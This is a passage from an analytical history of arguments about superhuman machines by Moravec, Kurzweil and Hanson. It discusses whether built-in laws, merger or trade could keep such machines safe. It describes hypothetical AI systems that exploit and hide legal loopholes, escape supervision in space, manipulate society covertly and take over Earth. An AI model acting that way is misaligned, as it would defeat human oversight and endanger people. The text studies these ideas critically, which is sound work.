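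Moravec expected the software to come from robotics. Computers could already play chess at grandmaster level, but no robot could see and pick up the pieces as well as an ordinary person. He attributed this gap to evolution, which had been perfecting sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while human reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Engineers would therefore have to repeat that evolution, adding abilities to robots a few at a time. He divided the process into four generations in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) and matched each generation to an animal in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998).

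| Decade | Instructions per second | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1 billion | Lizard | Perceiving, moving about and handling objects |
| 2010–2020 | 30 billion | Mouse | Learning from success and failure |
| 2020–2030 | 1 trillion | Monkey | Simulating an action before taking it |
| 2030–2040 | 30 trillion | Human | Reasoning |

Animals took about 570 million years to make the same progress. Moravec admitted in the preface that his schedule was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". In 1988 he had hoped that the simple cleaning and security robots then on sale would lead to better ones, but customers didn't want the simple robots and the companies that made them failed.

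Moravec's comparison with evolution concerns the robots' abilities and is little guide to what they would want. Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, but human customers would select Moravec's robots, at least at first, and would favour the ones that pleased them.

### Retirement from birth

Moravec expected that by about 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people. He saw that this would leave the robots' owners short of customers. People who lost factory jobs might sell services to one another, but they could keep buying food and goods only if money flowed back to them from the industries that made these things. Robots would not spend that money on human entertainers. At the extreme, robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

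Moravec proposed taxing the robot companies and paying the money out as pensions, lowering the retirement age step by step until it reached birth. Around 1993, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told the artist Dike Blair that he had "free-market reflexes" but could see no answer except redistribution. He also suggested international rules requiring robot companies to pay taxes to the people of whatever country they settled in.

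The pensions would last only as long as the companies kept paying, so Moravec gave most of his attention to controlling the companies. Only humans would vote. He had few qualms about keeping "even very superior thinking machines in disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build a robot to enjoy the role. A company's planning intelligence would be immensely powerful, but much simpler modules would determine which outcomes it pursued, and people could write the law into those modules. He imagined something like a much longer version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, perhaps the whole of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust provisions, and a weight on each provision to settle conflicts between them.

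Such a company would not want to cheat, but it might interpret a law creatively, so Moravec allowed for a period of tuning. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue, by refusing it services or by using force. Antitrust clauses would break up any company that grew too big, and other clauses would limit the powers companies could sell to people who meant harm.

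This was a more detailed plan for controlling superhuman machines than Yudkowsky or Forste offered in 1996. It relies on people choosing what the companies will want, rather than on the companies' wisdom or gratitude. The weak point is the tuning, which assumes that people will notice a bad interpretation while they can still correct it, although a mind clever enough to find a loophole may also be able to hide it.

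In 1995, the science-fiction writer Charles Platt raised a related difficulty with Moravec in *Superhumanism*, a profile for *Wired*. Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first set, and that the whole system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said that everything would depend on how people made it, and that crafting the machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

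### Machines beyond the law

Moravec's laws would hold on Earth, but he didn't expect the machines to stay there. Taxes on large and dangerous plants would be high, while space offered free sunlight and raw material from asteroids, so companies would move their research there. If the parent company then failed, its research division would be left without supervision, taxes or human customers. He described the result to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

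Moravec expected some people to join them by turning themselves into robots. He thought anyone who became a robot of unlimited power would be too dangerous to live among ordinary humans. He would let people do it if they gave up their pension, vote, police protection and right to live on Earth. In return, they would receive enough money to start a home in space. He called these emigrants and the orphaned companies "Exes", short for ex-humans and ex-companies.

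Moravec expected Exes to behave fairly well towards one another. Superintelligent foresight would let them settle most conflicts by compromise. They would remember their dealings with billions of others, so a cheat would soon run out of partners. Because even they could not foresee everything, they would keep some time-tested rules of conduct in a "constitution" that they rarely altered. He thought ex-companies would probably retain much of corporate law and ex-humans would probably remain decent, asking "why choose to become a psychopath?"

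In the same paper, Moravec gave reasons to doubt that any of this would protect people. An Ex that falls behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and another would then use its matter, energy and useful thoughts for its own purposes. He added that this might be the usual fate of humans who waited too long on Earth before going Ex. Decency among Exes means keeping bargains with those who can offer something in return. Moravec also expected the constitutions to evolve, with the more effective ones spreading, and an Ex that never meets a human gains nothing from a rule about sparing humans.

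The mathematician Roger Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He wrote that natural selection had controlled the fate of living things for billions of years, but he found it almost inconceivable that anyone could trust a similar process among computer programs.

Moravec suggested extending the police clauses into a planetary defence to protect Earth. But he expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth because it was freer and more competitive, so the defenders would fall further behind the machines they were guarding against. A year later he told Platt what he expected when those machines wanted the planet: "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions." He thought the takeover would be "swift and painless" because people wouldn't realise what was happening.

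Moravec therefore meant his safeguards to make humanity's retirement comfortable, but he never claimed that they would make it permanent. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he wrote that "tame" superintelligences could support people "for a while", but that the future belonged to the "wild" ones.

### What a child inherits

Moravec told Platt that robots' goals would be "imitations of ours" because robots would learn everything they knew from people. Calling robots our children makes this sound safer than it is. A human child gets both genes and an upbringing from its parents, and it can learn to care about other people largely because it is born with the capacity to do so. A robot gets only the upbringing, so an engineer has to supply whatever takes the place of the genes.

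In *After Life*, Moravec described how a robot could learn to be kind. Its conditioning system uses "success" messages to make an action more likely in future and "trouble" messages to make it less likely. A simulator predicts how people will react, using a rough model of their states of mind. If another module sent a trouble message whenever the simulator showed someone in distress, the robot would learn "to act in a kindly manner".

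In *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), his New Yorker review of *Mind Children*, Brad Leithauser quoted a similar example from Moravec, a large, dangerous robot that feels "pain" whenever its sensors detect a human, which makes it shy of people and less likely to injure them. Moravec told Blair that love would be natural in a robot "designed to serve a human being", because it would work out what made its owner happy and adjust its behaviour accordingly.

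Suppose the engineer leaves out the module that detects distress. The robot can still cook, repair cars, plan its day and predict people's feelings as accurately as before. But it has no reason to avoid upsetting anyone, and if frightening a tenant gets the cleaning done faster, its conditioning will teach it to frighten tenants. If the engineer connects the module backwards, so that distress counts as success, the robot will learn to be cruel. Every version of the robot descends from humans and learned its skills from them, but whether it also cares about them depends on this one module.

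Even a machine that shared human goals might be dangerous, because people want power and territory as well as one another's happiness. Shared goals can cause conflict, as when two farmers fight over a field they both want.

The parent–child analogy better supports Moravec's judgement about replacement. Most parents hope that their children will outlive them, and Moravec described the machines as "ourselves in more potent form". He wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

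But children don't normally cause their parents' deaths; they console parents who would die anyway. Being glad to leave a house to a son doesn't mean agreeing to die early so that he can have it. Moravec's machines would cut short everyone's life, including the lives of babies and of people who never wanted such heirs.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected early robots to act as "literal-minded slaves", and a year later he described law-abiding companies as "happy to die to ensure their legality". These descriptions are very different from his comparison of robots to children, since few parents would want to raise a child like that. His best reasons for expecting benevolence applied to machines that engineers had built to obey, but he expected the universe to be inherited by machines that had escaped control.

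Whether a machine with human skills but no human concern would be a worthy heir depends on what one hopes will outlast humanity. Moravec spoke mostly of thought, discovery and stories. He asked Platt whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", and he pointed out that an ice age, a meteor or a change in the Sun could wipe out a species that stayed as it was. If thought, discovery and stories are what should survive, a brilliant machine without sympathy might qualify, but it would not qualify for someone who thinks affection is also worth passing on.

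Platt also asked about people who didn't want any of this, and Moravec gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. He said that progress is "inflicted on people", just as evolution is, and that people like himself had no more influence over it than mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. But he also said that the free market would give everyone a choice, first whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, and so on. Customers would be choosing whether to buy a robot, not whether humanity should end, and people who never bought one would share the same fate.

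### Replacement as survival

Another reason Moravec refused to call this extinction was that some of the machines might be us. In *Mind Children* he held what he called the "pattern-identity position", that a person is the pattern of activity in a brain and body, and the matter that carries it is unimportant. On this view, a person stays alive as long as the pattern continues, even in a computer.

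He made the case with an imaginary operation, which he described in *After Life* as well:

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans the top layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it.
2. The surgeon adjusts the program until it produces nearly the same signals as the living tissue.
3. The patient presses a button that temporarily puts the program in the tissue's place, and checks that nothing feels different.
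4. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer.
5. When the skull is empty the surgeon withdraws its hand and the old body dies. The patient wakes in a new one.

Because no single step seems to kill the patient, the whole procedure may seem survivable. Penrose, who found the passage horrific, suggested instead that the patient's awareness might fade away while the computer carried on. A patient might not notice the loss of a small part of his brain, and as the surgeon removed more, less of him would remain to notice anything. The button can't show which interpretation is right, because an accurate program sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue did, and the patient would report no difference in either case.

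If the operation does preserve people, they can join their successors. Once uploaded, people could run a thousand times faster, keep backup copies in case of accidents and travel between planets as a laser signal. They could also exchange memories and skills with other minds, and Moravec thought the temptation to replace one's own talents with better ones would be overwhelming. In the long run, he wrote, "you will remember mostly other people's experiences". After enough exchanges, an uploaded human and a machine that had never been human might contain much the same mixture of memories and skills. It would then hardly matter which one had inherited the Earth, and humanity's succession by machines would look like survival.

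The problem follows from Moravec's own definition of a person as a pattern. Under that definition, a person survives only as long as the pattern does, and someone who has traded away most of his memories, skills and personality has lost most of it. Leithauser thought humanity might be lost even sooner, on the day people made themselves immortal, because mortality shapes human life so thoroughly that a person who could not die might not be human.

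Moravec thought that people who never uploaded might still be resurrected. He expected future machines to be interested in their ancestors, just as people are interested in the origins of life. With enough computing power, they could trace atomic events backwards and recreate every human who had ever lived. He told Platt that this would require very little of them, and that they were "much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are". Penrose called the method a total misconception, because nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough to calculate the past from it, however powerful the computer. If the method fails, Moravec offers people who stay human only the prospect of being remembered.

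### Weizenbaum and the question of consciousness

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, according to Platt's profile. Weizenbaum was born in Berlin to Jewish parents, escaped to America in 1936, and wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. He accused Moravec of aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity", and defended the phrase in an interview from the end of the 1990s (Pörksen, *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*).

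Weizenbaum objected to the idea that a human being is an information-processing machine and nothing more, and saw little point in debating whether anyone could build Moravec's robots. The Nazis had helped to legitimise mass murder by describing Jews as vermin. He thought machine metaphors destroy reverence for people in the same way and make their disappearance begin to seem bearable. He didn't think Moravec was a Nazi, but he said Moravec and the Nazis had in common "the degradation of the human and the fantasy of a perfect new man". He attributed the talk of robots as "children" to men's envy of women's ability to bear children.

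The remark about envy is a guess at Moravec's motives and doesn't address his reasoning. Platt had wondered about something similar, since cancer treatment had left Moravec infertile, and Moravec replied that his obsession with robots was much older than the cancer. The charge of degradation is stronger, because Moravec did want his readers to find the end of humanity bearable. But the Nazis called some people vermin in order to kill them, while Moravec valued minds so highly that he hoped to bring back the dead. Apart from the historical parallel, Weizenbaum gave no evidence that people who think of the mind as a machine treat others worse.

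Moravec's published response to critics of this kind was short. Easton (1999), in *The Reference Library*, quotes his remark in *Robot* that among many nice reviews of the earlier book "an angry few" had used words like "horrific", "nightmare" and "immoral". When Platt said that the machines would bring about our demise, Moravec only repeated the analogy that his critics reject, answering that he didn't consider this a demise any more than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents.

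Moravec gave more attention to consciousness, where Penrose had raised the most serious objection to welcoming robot heirs. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a computer could imitate everything a brain does without being aware of anything. If Searle is right, robots could surpass people at every task while feeling nothing, and Earth could be "ruled by insentient robots". They might inherit human science and music but would enjoy neither. Penrose himself thought this unlikely. He believed that understanding depends on physical processes no computer can reproduce, so he expected people to stay in charge.

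Moravec answered that a robot able to model people's feelings would apply the same model to itself and describe itself as loving or afraid. He asked Platt how anyone could prove that a robot wasn't conscious if it said it was and seemed to be. In *Robot* he replied to nine objections to machine intelligence, in the manner of Alan Turing's 1950 paper, including that machines have no inner experience and that they will never be kind or moral. In an interview in *Robots Rising* (Molloy 2001), which a subscriber forwarded to the Extropians list, he said that he respected Penrose but that Penrose had got hold of "the wrong end of the stick" about AI.

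Moravec's answer to Platt leaves open whether the robot is conscious, since it implies that nobody can prove it either way. That uncertainty may be reason enough to treat the robot with consideration, but giving robots the planet and letting the only beings known to be conscious die out would require a much stronger justification.

### Succession in 2026

Moravec said almost nothing in public for nearly two decades, then agreed to an interview in 2026, when he was 77. The independent writer Gwern had prepared questions for him that April and published them as *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026). Two of the questions were whether Moravec still thought displacement by robots was the best people could hope for, and whether laws built into robot companies still looked like a workable way to align AI with human wishes.

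Huxiu published a Chinese account of Moravec's interview, *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), on 24 July. According to this account, he thought AI was roughly on the course he had predicted, but he admitted one important mistake. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules programmed for particular abilities, whereas modern neural networks develop their abilities from data.

That mistake undermines the safeguards Moravec proposed in 1994, which required simple modules, separate from the machine's reasoning, where people could specify its goals. According to Huxiu, he now thinks that people cannot bind such systems, that the relationship could end in an Oedipal conflict (Oedipus killed his father), and that humanity will have to make way whatever happens. Although he has lost much of his reason to expect the heirs to be kind, he still sees no evil in humanity's replacement, because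 no species lasts for ever and one generation naturally replaces another.

Others in the industry look forward to heirs of this sort. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026), published in The Guardian on 31 May, opens with a dinner party in Silicon Valley. The host told a table of AI workers how amazing it was to be the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload themselves instead. The story comes from a guest who was paraphrasing the host, so it is weak evidence of how many people think this way.

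A man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories told the writer Ruxandra Teslo, with much less enthusiasm, that he expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome but could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and he thought it better than everyone dying. In *Handing over humanity* (11 November 2026), Teslo reported that many people in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, though she had lived there for only three weeks. She objected that even the optimistic visions leave people little room to determine their own future. Moravec had expected human pensioners to keep the vote, but to use it mainly to protect their pensions.

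## Kurzweil's argument that humans and machines will merge

In Moravec's account, people could join their mechanical heirs by uploading, but most of those heirs had never been human. Ray Kurzweil expected merging with machines to become a normal part of life. People would gradually add machine parts to their own minds until they became superintelligent themselves. There would be no separate race of machines, so nobody would need to ask how it would treat humans.

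Kurzweil set out this argument in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (Kurzweil, 1999) and at greater length in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). He was already known for his inventions, including a machine that read print aloud to blind people. Moravec and More were among the experts who reviewed the second book before publication.

### From implants to nanobots

According to *'Human' machines*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that neural implants would spread beyond disabled people in the 2020s and that most people would have them to improve their senses, memory, thinking and creativity. Penguin Random House's page for the book adds that the difference between people and computers would eventually blur, and that people would believe machines that claimed to be conscious.

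By 2005 Kurzweil was relying mainly on nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the capillaries of the brain. He forecast the following steps:

1. By the late 2020s, researchers have detailed models of every region of the brain. Engineers use them to build "strong AI", by which he meant AI with the full range of human intelligence, by 2029.
2. Around 2030, nanobots enter people's brains through the bloodstream and exchange signals with nearby neurons.
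3. The nanobots add fast wireless links to the brain's hundred trillion slow connections. They also connect the person directly to AI outside the skull.
4. By the end of the 2030s, the machine part of people's thinking begins to predominate. By the mid-2040s, machine intelligence is billions of times more powerful than the biological kind.

Kurzweil expected the balance to shift from biological to machine intelligence. He estimated that a human brain performs about ten thousand trillion calculations a second and will never do much better, whereas the power of computers was doubling roughly every year. He expected merging with machines to be controversial only briefly, because each change would be small and have obvious benefits, and he pointed out how quickly people had accepted in vitro fertilisation.

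### What has to be true

The forecast could come true and still leave people in danger. To show that they would be safe, Kurzweil needs four premises:

- Merger arrives before independent AI, or together with it. Otherwise people will face a separate superintelligence after all.
- The person survives each step. Otherwise the merged mind is somebody else.
- Human values survive the growth of the machine part. Otherwise the person may live on as someone he would now fear.
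- People who don't merge are safe. Otherwise the argument protects only those who accept the technology.

On survival, Kurzweil agreed with Moravec that a person is a pattern, not a particular collection of matter. The philosopher Susan Schneider disputes that anyone can rely on this view. "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you," she warns, as quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). She thinks people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it.

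If Schneider is right, merger could go badly wrong while appearing to go well. Everyone would report feeling fine, as in Moravec's imaginary operation, so nobody would have a reason to stop. This danger differs from that of hostile machines because the minds left at the end might be perfectly kind.

### Whose goals govern a mind that is mostly machine?

Some simple figures show how fast the balance would shift. Suppose the biological part of a mind has a capacity of 1, which never changes. The machine part starts at 0.01 and doubles every year, so after *n* years its share of the whole mind is

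0.01 × 2ⁿ ÷ (1 + 0.01 × 2ⁿ).

| Year | Biological part | Machine part | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.64 | 39% |
| 7 | 1 | 1.28 | 56% |
| 10 | 1 | 10.24 | 91% |
| 17 | 1 | 1,310.72 | 99.92% |

If the process began in 2030, the machine part would overtake the biological part in 2037, which fits Kurzweil's forecast. By 2047 the biological part would be less than a thousandth of the mind. Starting with a machine part ten times smaller would delay the crossing by only three years, to 2040.

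The biological part of a merged person can stay in control, however, even if the machine part has far more capacity. If the machine part only stores memories, translates languages and does sums on request, the person's goals can remain in the biological part. This is a fair description of the first few years of the merger.

Kurzweil's argument is harder to believe for the later stages of the merger. When he wrote, electronic circuits were already more than a million times faster than the brain's signalling. In the second that the biological part of a merged mind spent considering one proposal, the machine part could take a million further steps. The biological part could approve general policies, but it would have to leave nearly everything else to the machine part, including the choice of which proposals the biological part considered.

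Something has to guide the machine part of a merged person when it acts unsupervised. An engineer might copy the owner's values into it, and the result would then depend on how well the engineer copied them. Or the machine part might have goals it learned itself or got from its manufacturer. Either way, people would still have to ask whether the implant was benevolent, as they had asked about robots.

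The machine part could also change what the biological part wants. Kurzweil's nanobots would create virtual reality by replacing the signals from a person's senses, intercepting the signals to his muscles and producing the brain activity that underlies emotions. A device that can do this can make its owner content with almost anything. In one of the book's imaginary conversations, a character named Molly says people can leave a bad virtual experience only if they still control the software, and Kurzweil agrees that "we do need to be concerned with that". He also thought governments would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor the software running in people's brains.

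Values could drift even if nobody interfered. Suppose a person lost 2 per cent of his remaining values with each yearly upgrade, a loss he would hardly notice. He would have kept about 71 per cent after 17 upgrades and about 36 per cent after 50. Real values don't shrink at a fixed rate, and a person who noticed a change might undo it. But he would be deciding after his values had changed, and he might prefer the new ones.

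Kurzweil called the process "easily reversible" because the nanobots could all be directed to leave. In year 1, a person could return to his old self with little loss. In year 17, he would lose more than 99.9 per cent of his mind, and the machine part would do almost all the thinking about whether to reverse the process.

In a remark quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil said enhanced people would be funnier, sexier and better at music, and would "exemplify all the things that we value in humans" to a greater degree. But a technology that amplifies wit can also amplify cruelty and ambition. Even if the merger preserved everyone's values, some people's values would be bad. Vinge worried about what enhanced humans might do, and Kurzweil himself wrote that the new technologies would "empower destructive ideologies".

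### Two meanings of "us"

Kurzweil also argued more broadly that all the machine intelligence people created would be human, whether or not it was inside anyone's head. He wrote that "nonbiological intelligence should still be considered human" because it would derive entirely from human-machine civilisation and engineers would base it partly on the human brain.

Kurzweil tests this argument in an imaginary dialogue with Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker. Ludd complains that a machine the size of a marble will outperform all of humanity. Kurzweil replies that "that marble is still human, even if not biological". Ludd retorts that by the same reasoning people are basically bacteria, since they evolved from them. Kurzweil grants that people are a product of evolution, and says they are destined to evolve into the intelligence of the Singularity, just as bacteria were destined to evolve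 into a species that makes technology.

That answer should worry anyone in the position of the bacteria, because people descend from single-celled organisms but feel no loyalty to them, and use antibiotics to kill the ones that make them ill.

Kurzweil's claim that the machines will be "us" can mean that living people will continue as those machines, or that human civilisation will have produced them. Only the first meaning gives people some protection, because a person who has become a machine has the usual reasons to look after himself. Things that human civilisation produces can still endanger people, as nuclear weapons do. The merger argument starts from people who put machines in their own brains, but its conclusion covers machines that have never been part of anyone.

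Kurzweil knew that the word "human" could become hard to define. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000, with the winnings going to charity, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. The two men took months to agree on the rules. Among other things, they had to decide whether a judge with machine parts in his brain would still count as human.

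### People who decline

People who refuse the nanobots will still face minds far greater than their own, as they would if nobody merged. Kurzweil discusses their situation in a conversation between Molly, who lives in 2004, and George, an artificial mind from 2048. Kurzweil says he expects minds like George to have great respect for their biological heritage, and George calls it "reverence". Molly concludes that she will be George's "revered pet", which is not what she wants.

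Molly also fears that the machines will want the matter and energy she uses. Kurzweil answers that the biosphere contains less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so the machines would give up very little by preserving it. He compares this with people's efforts to preserve the rainforest. Molly replies sarcastically that people are doing a wonderful job with the rainforest.

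If keeping people alive takes few resources, machines have one less reason to harm them, but they would still need a reason to protect them. A builder could rescue thousands of insects from a site before digging the foundations, for a tiny fraction of the cost of the house, but builders almost never do. The comparison with the solar system also understates the share of resources people would need in the early years. While the machines are still mostly on Earth, the farmland and electricity that keep people alive would be a large share of what the machines could use.

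Even if nobody harms them, the unenhanced might have little say in their own future. In a list of predictions for the computer graphics magazine CGW (2000), Kurzweil wrote that people who did not use implants would be "unable to meaningfully participate in dialogs with those who do". They could hardly bargain for their own protection, or judge whether others were keeping a bargain made on their behalf. Many people would then accept implants for fear of being left behind, which weakens Kurzweil's claim that each step will happen because people want it.

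### What Kurzweil conceded in 2005

In his chapter on the dangers of technology, Kurzweil asked who could be sure that robots more intelligent than people would remain "reliably friendly to mere biological humans". He would not have needed to ask this if merging humans with machines removed the danger. He went on to call intelligence "inherently impossible to control" and wrote that there would be "no absolute protection against strong AI".

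Kurzweil recommended safeguards for nanotechnology, such as building microscopic machines that cannot copy themselves without fetching instructions from a secure central computer. He thought this approach would be useless against strong AI because an intelligent machine would find a way around it. He considered Yudkowsky's proposals for "friendly AI", meaning AI designed to benefit humanity, useful for discussion, but wrote that nobody could yet devise a strategy that would guarantee an AI's values.

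Kurzweil put his hopes in the market and in the culture of the society that builds the machines. His argument from the market, which he admitted was "subtle", was that strong AI would emerge from many separate projects, each step would have to win acceptance from customers, and the results would end up inside people. He concluded that strong AI "will reflect our values because it will be us". He warned that secret government programmes and underground research would make dangerous uses more likely to dominate.

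Customers can punish products that harm them, so an implant that gave its users migraines or made them hate their children would not sell for long. But an implant that helped its users cheat everyone else might sell very well, because the victims are not the buyers. Customers with implants would also judge the next model with minds that the last one had helped to shape.

Markets also correct mistakes only after someone has made them. On the same page Kurzweil reported Yudkowsky's warning that nobody can recall a self-improving AI once it is loose, so its makers must "get it right the first time" and its initial design must have "zero nonrecoverable errors". If Yudkowsky was right, customers would have no chance to reject a flawed first version.

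Kurzweil also hoped that machines would absorb the values of the people around them. His main strategy was to make future AI more likely to respect liberty, tolerance, knowledge and diversity, and he thought the best way was to foster those values in society now. "If this sounds vague, it is", he added. He also acknowledged that people did not seem to agree on what human values should be. A machine that absorbed society's values would also absorb its disagreements, and might learn more from what people reward than from what they say they admire.

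He expected the influence of human values to weaken with time. At first biological and machine intelligence would work closely together, and the values of its creators would govern how people used their new powers. Eventually a "postbiological era" would follow. The merger argument needs human values to survive as the machine part grows, but its leading advocate wrote of this era only that "it is to be hoped that our values will remain influential".

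Bill Hibbard, who wrote about designing safe AI, rejected the reasoning that led Kurzweil to this strategy. Kurzweil had claimed that no purely technical strategy could work, because a greater intelligence will always get around the measures of a lesser one. Hibbard replied in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* that a greater intelligence will not do so if its designers make it not want to. He also wanted governments to regulate AI under collectively agreed rules, as democratic countries do with nuclear weapons and dangerous viruses.

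Kurzweil, like Yudkowsky in 1996, had assumed that the machine would want to escape. Hibbard still has to explain how designers could give a machine the right aims, but he identifies a way to influence its behaviour that Kurzweil had dismissed too quickly.

### If independent AI comes first

In 2005 Kurzweil expected strong AI by 2029 and mind-expanding nanobots around 2030, so even on his own schedule merger would not come before strong AI. *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?*, a critic's response to Kurzweil, argues that AI would arrive much further ahead of the nanotechnology. Brain imaging was already giving researchers a rough diagram of how the brain's functions fit together, and by most estimates powerful enough computers already existed, though they were expensive. The critic therefore expected programmers to build an artificial intelligence "well before nanotechnology makes neuron-level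 brain scans possible". Kurzweil had once told the critic that no other reviewer had called his predictions too conservative.

If the critic was right, people would encounter a separate superintelligence before they could become superintelligent themselves. Kurzweil called machine intelligence human partly because he expected engineers to copy the workings of the brain, but an AI that programmers developed without detailed brain scans might share few of those workings.

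Kurzweil answered such fears by arguing that strong AI would be deeply integrated into civilisation and so would never confront people as an outsider. But depending on AI systems gives those systems power over people. Kurzweil noted that if every AI system in the world stopped working, banks would close and most transport and communications would fail, though he joked that the systems were not yet smart enough to organise such a conspiracy.

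Nineteen years later, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil was still predicting a merger. According to Penguin's summary of the book, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and become superintelligent in the 2030s, and by 2045 people will be able to connect their brains directly to it. Publishers Weekly's review quotes Kurzweil's prediction that people will engineer the necessary brain–computer interfaces "aided by superhuman AI".

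In this version of the merger argument, a superhuman machine helps design the hardware that goes into people's brains. This is a serious difficulty, because merger was supposed to spare people from having to trust such a machine. People may be able to merge safely if the machine is benevolent, but in that case they were already safe without merging. The interface would also give a machine that isn't benevolent access to their thoughts.

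Kurzweil had also begun to ask who would be in charge of an enhanced mind. In *The Promise and Peril of AI* (Kurzweil, 2024), an extract from the book, he predicted that people would start adding machine parts to their decision-making in the 2030s and that their thinking would be largely nonbiological by the end of that decade. He asked where the human decision-making would be, but did not say. He advised readers to work on making AI systems safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing rather than pin their hopes on "the unstable distinction between humans and AI".

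In 2005 he had seen no workable technical strategy, but he now called one line of research promising. It aims to make an AI report everything relevant that it knows, instead of what it thinks people want to hear. He doubted that explanations alone would be enough, since even the best human Go player could not fully follow the reasoning of a far stronger program. He also feared that an arms race between military powers would lead them to neglect safety.

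Kurzweil still made the market argument in 2024, but more cautiously. He introduced it as "one hopeful argument" and wrote that AI would be us "in an important sense". He thought the most important safeguard was to protect and improve human governance and social institutions. This is close to his earlier advice to foster good values, but it requires people to do more than wait to merge with the technology.

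Kurzweil had not changed his dates by September 2026. That month, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report from itmania.hu, reported that he stood by 2029 and expected people to multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045 by merging with machines. He also became product and vision adviser to Subsense, a Silicon Valley start-up, that month, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026). Subsense is developing a brain–computer interface made from nanoparticles that users would snort, which would avoid the surgery that Elon Musk's Neuralink requires.

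In November, Kurzweil told Fortune that putting language and purpose inside a machine had "already been done". "It did not come from Mars. We created that," he said, and he described it as a way for people to expand who they are. He was again arguing that the machine is part of people because people made it. The company he was advising was still developing a way to connect people's brains to such a machine.

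## The argument from trade, law and property rights

Kurzweil expected people to be safe because they would become the machines. The economist Robin Hanson thought people could live safely alongside separate machines that felt nothing for them, as long as both lived under the same laws. People seldom rely on affection for their safety. A shopkeeper and a customer who dislike each other still do business, because both gain from the sale and the police would arrest either one for robbing the other.

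### Why short people don't kill tall people

Hanson (1994) first made the argument about uploads, in *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*. He asked what would happen if uploading became possible before engineers could design an intelligent machine from scratch. Uploads would work cheaply and multiply as fast as factories could build hardware for them, so he considered whether they might seize power.

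He compared this with short people rising up to kill all the tall people. Most societies contain many groups that could take over if their members coordinated, but they rarely try. Short people know that if they kill the tall people tonight, blond people might be next, and nobody can tell where the killing would end. They also live and work among tall people, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters.

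Hanson therefore wanted uploads to live among ordinary people and to lend, buy and sell through the same institutions. He advised against banishing them to space or the sea and thought it might be "especially unwise" to tax them very heavily or treat them as property. In a footnote, he extended the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

The comparison fits uploads better than AIs. An upload begins with a human mind and may have human friends, while an AI might be incapable of friendship. An AI could still fear being killed next, but that fear is the strongest deterrent when a massacre has no obvious stopping point. Height varies by degrees, so anyone who helps kill "the tall" may later be counted as tall himself. The line between humans and machines is much sharper, so a machine that helped kill humans could be fairly confident of not becoming a target.

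### Deterrence and policing, August–September 1996

Hanson brought the argument to the Extropians list on 26 August 1996, in reply to More, who had urged researchers to pay attention to the values they built into superintelligences. In *Re: Thinking about the future*, Hanson (1996) wrote that More attributed "too much to values and too little to social institutions". He argued that the United States is usually at peace with Mexico for reasons that have little to do with how much Americans value Mexican lives. He pointed instead to the armies that deter other nations, the laws that deter crime, and the various ways people need one another. He saw little to fear from AIs that owned property, were free, and had allied themselves with different nations and corporations, though he warned More to fear AIs that could do More's job better and for less money.

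Such restraints failed in his own example in 1846, when the United States, which was stronger than Mexico and wanted land, went to war and took about half of Mexico's territory. Deterrence and mutual need protect people who can seriously harm an attacker or who have something to offer.

Another subscriber asked whether Hanson meant that a somewhat malicious AI would leave people alone because harming them was illegal. On 30 August Hanson confirmed that he did, and said that in the worst case people would hunt the machine down and kill it. If that threat was too weak, they might also kill all its kin. He called this "an ancient idea". Such threats work only if people can carry them out, and threatening the machine's kin, which for a program might mean its copies, also requires that the machine care what happens to them.

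Bostrom answered on 3 September. He agreed that people could switch off a moderately clever AI that misbehaved in a laboratory, and that even one running a banking system would probably do no worse than cause large economic losses. But he warned, in the passage that Forste tried to answer, that a single malicious machine a million times faster than a human brain could probably destroy humanity within decades. It might do so through small changes whose effects only it could foresee, such as nudging a medical experiment towards producing a deadly virus, or an incident between China and the United States towards escalating hatred. How easily it could do this would depend on how many regularities in human society remained for it to discover, since even a brilliant manipulator couldn't reliably steer a society that was mostly chaotic.

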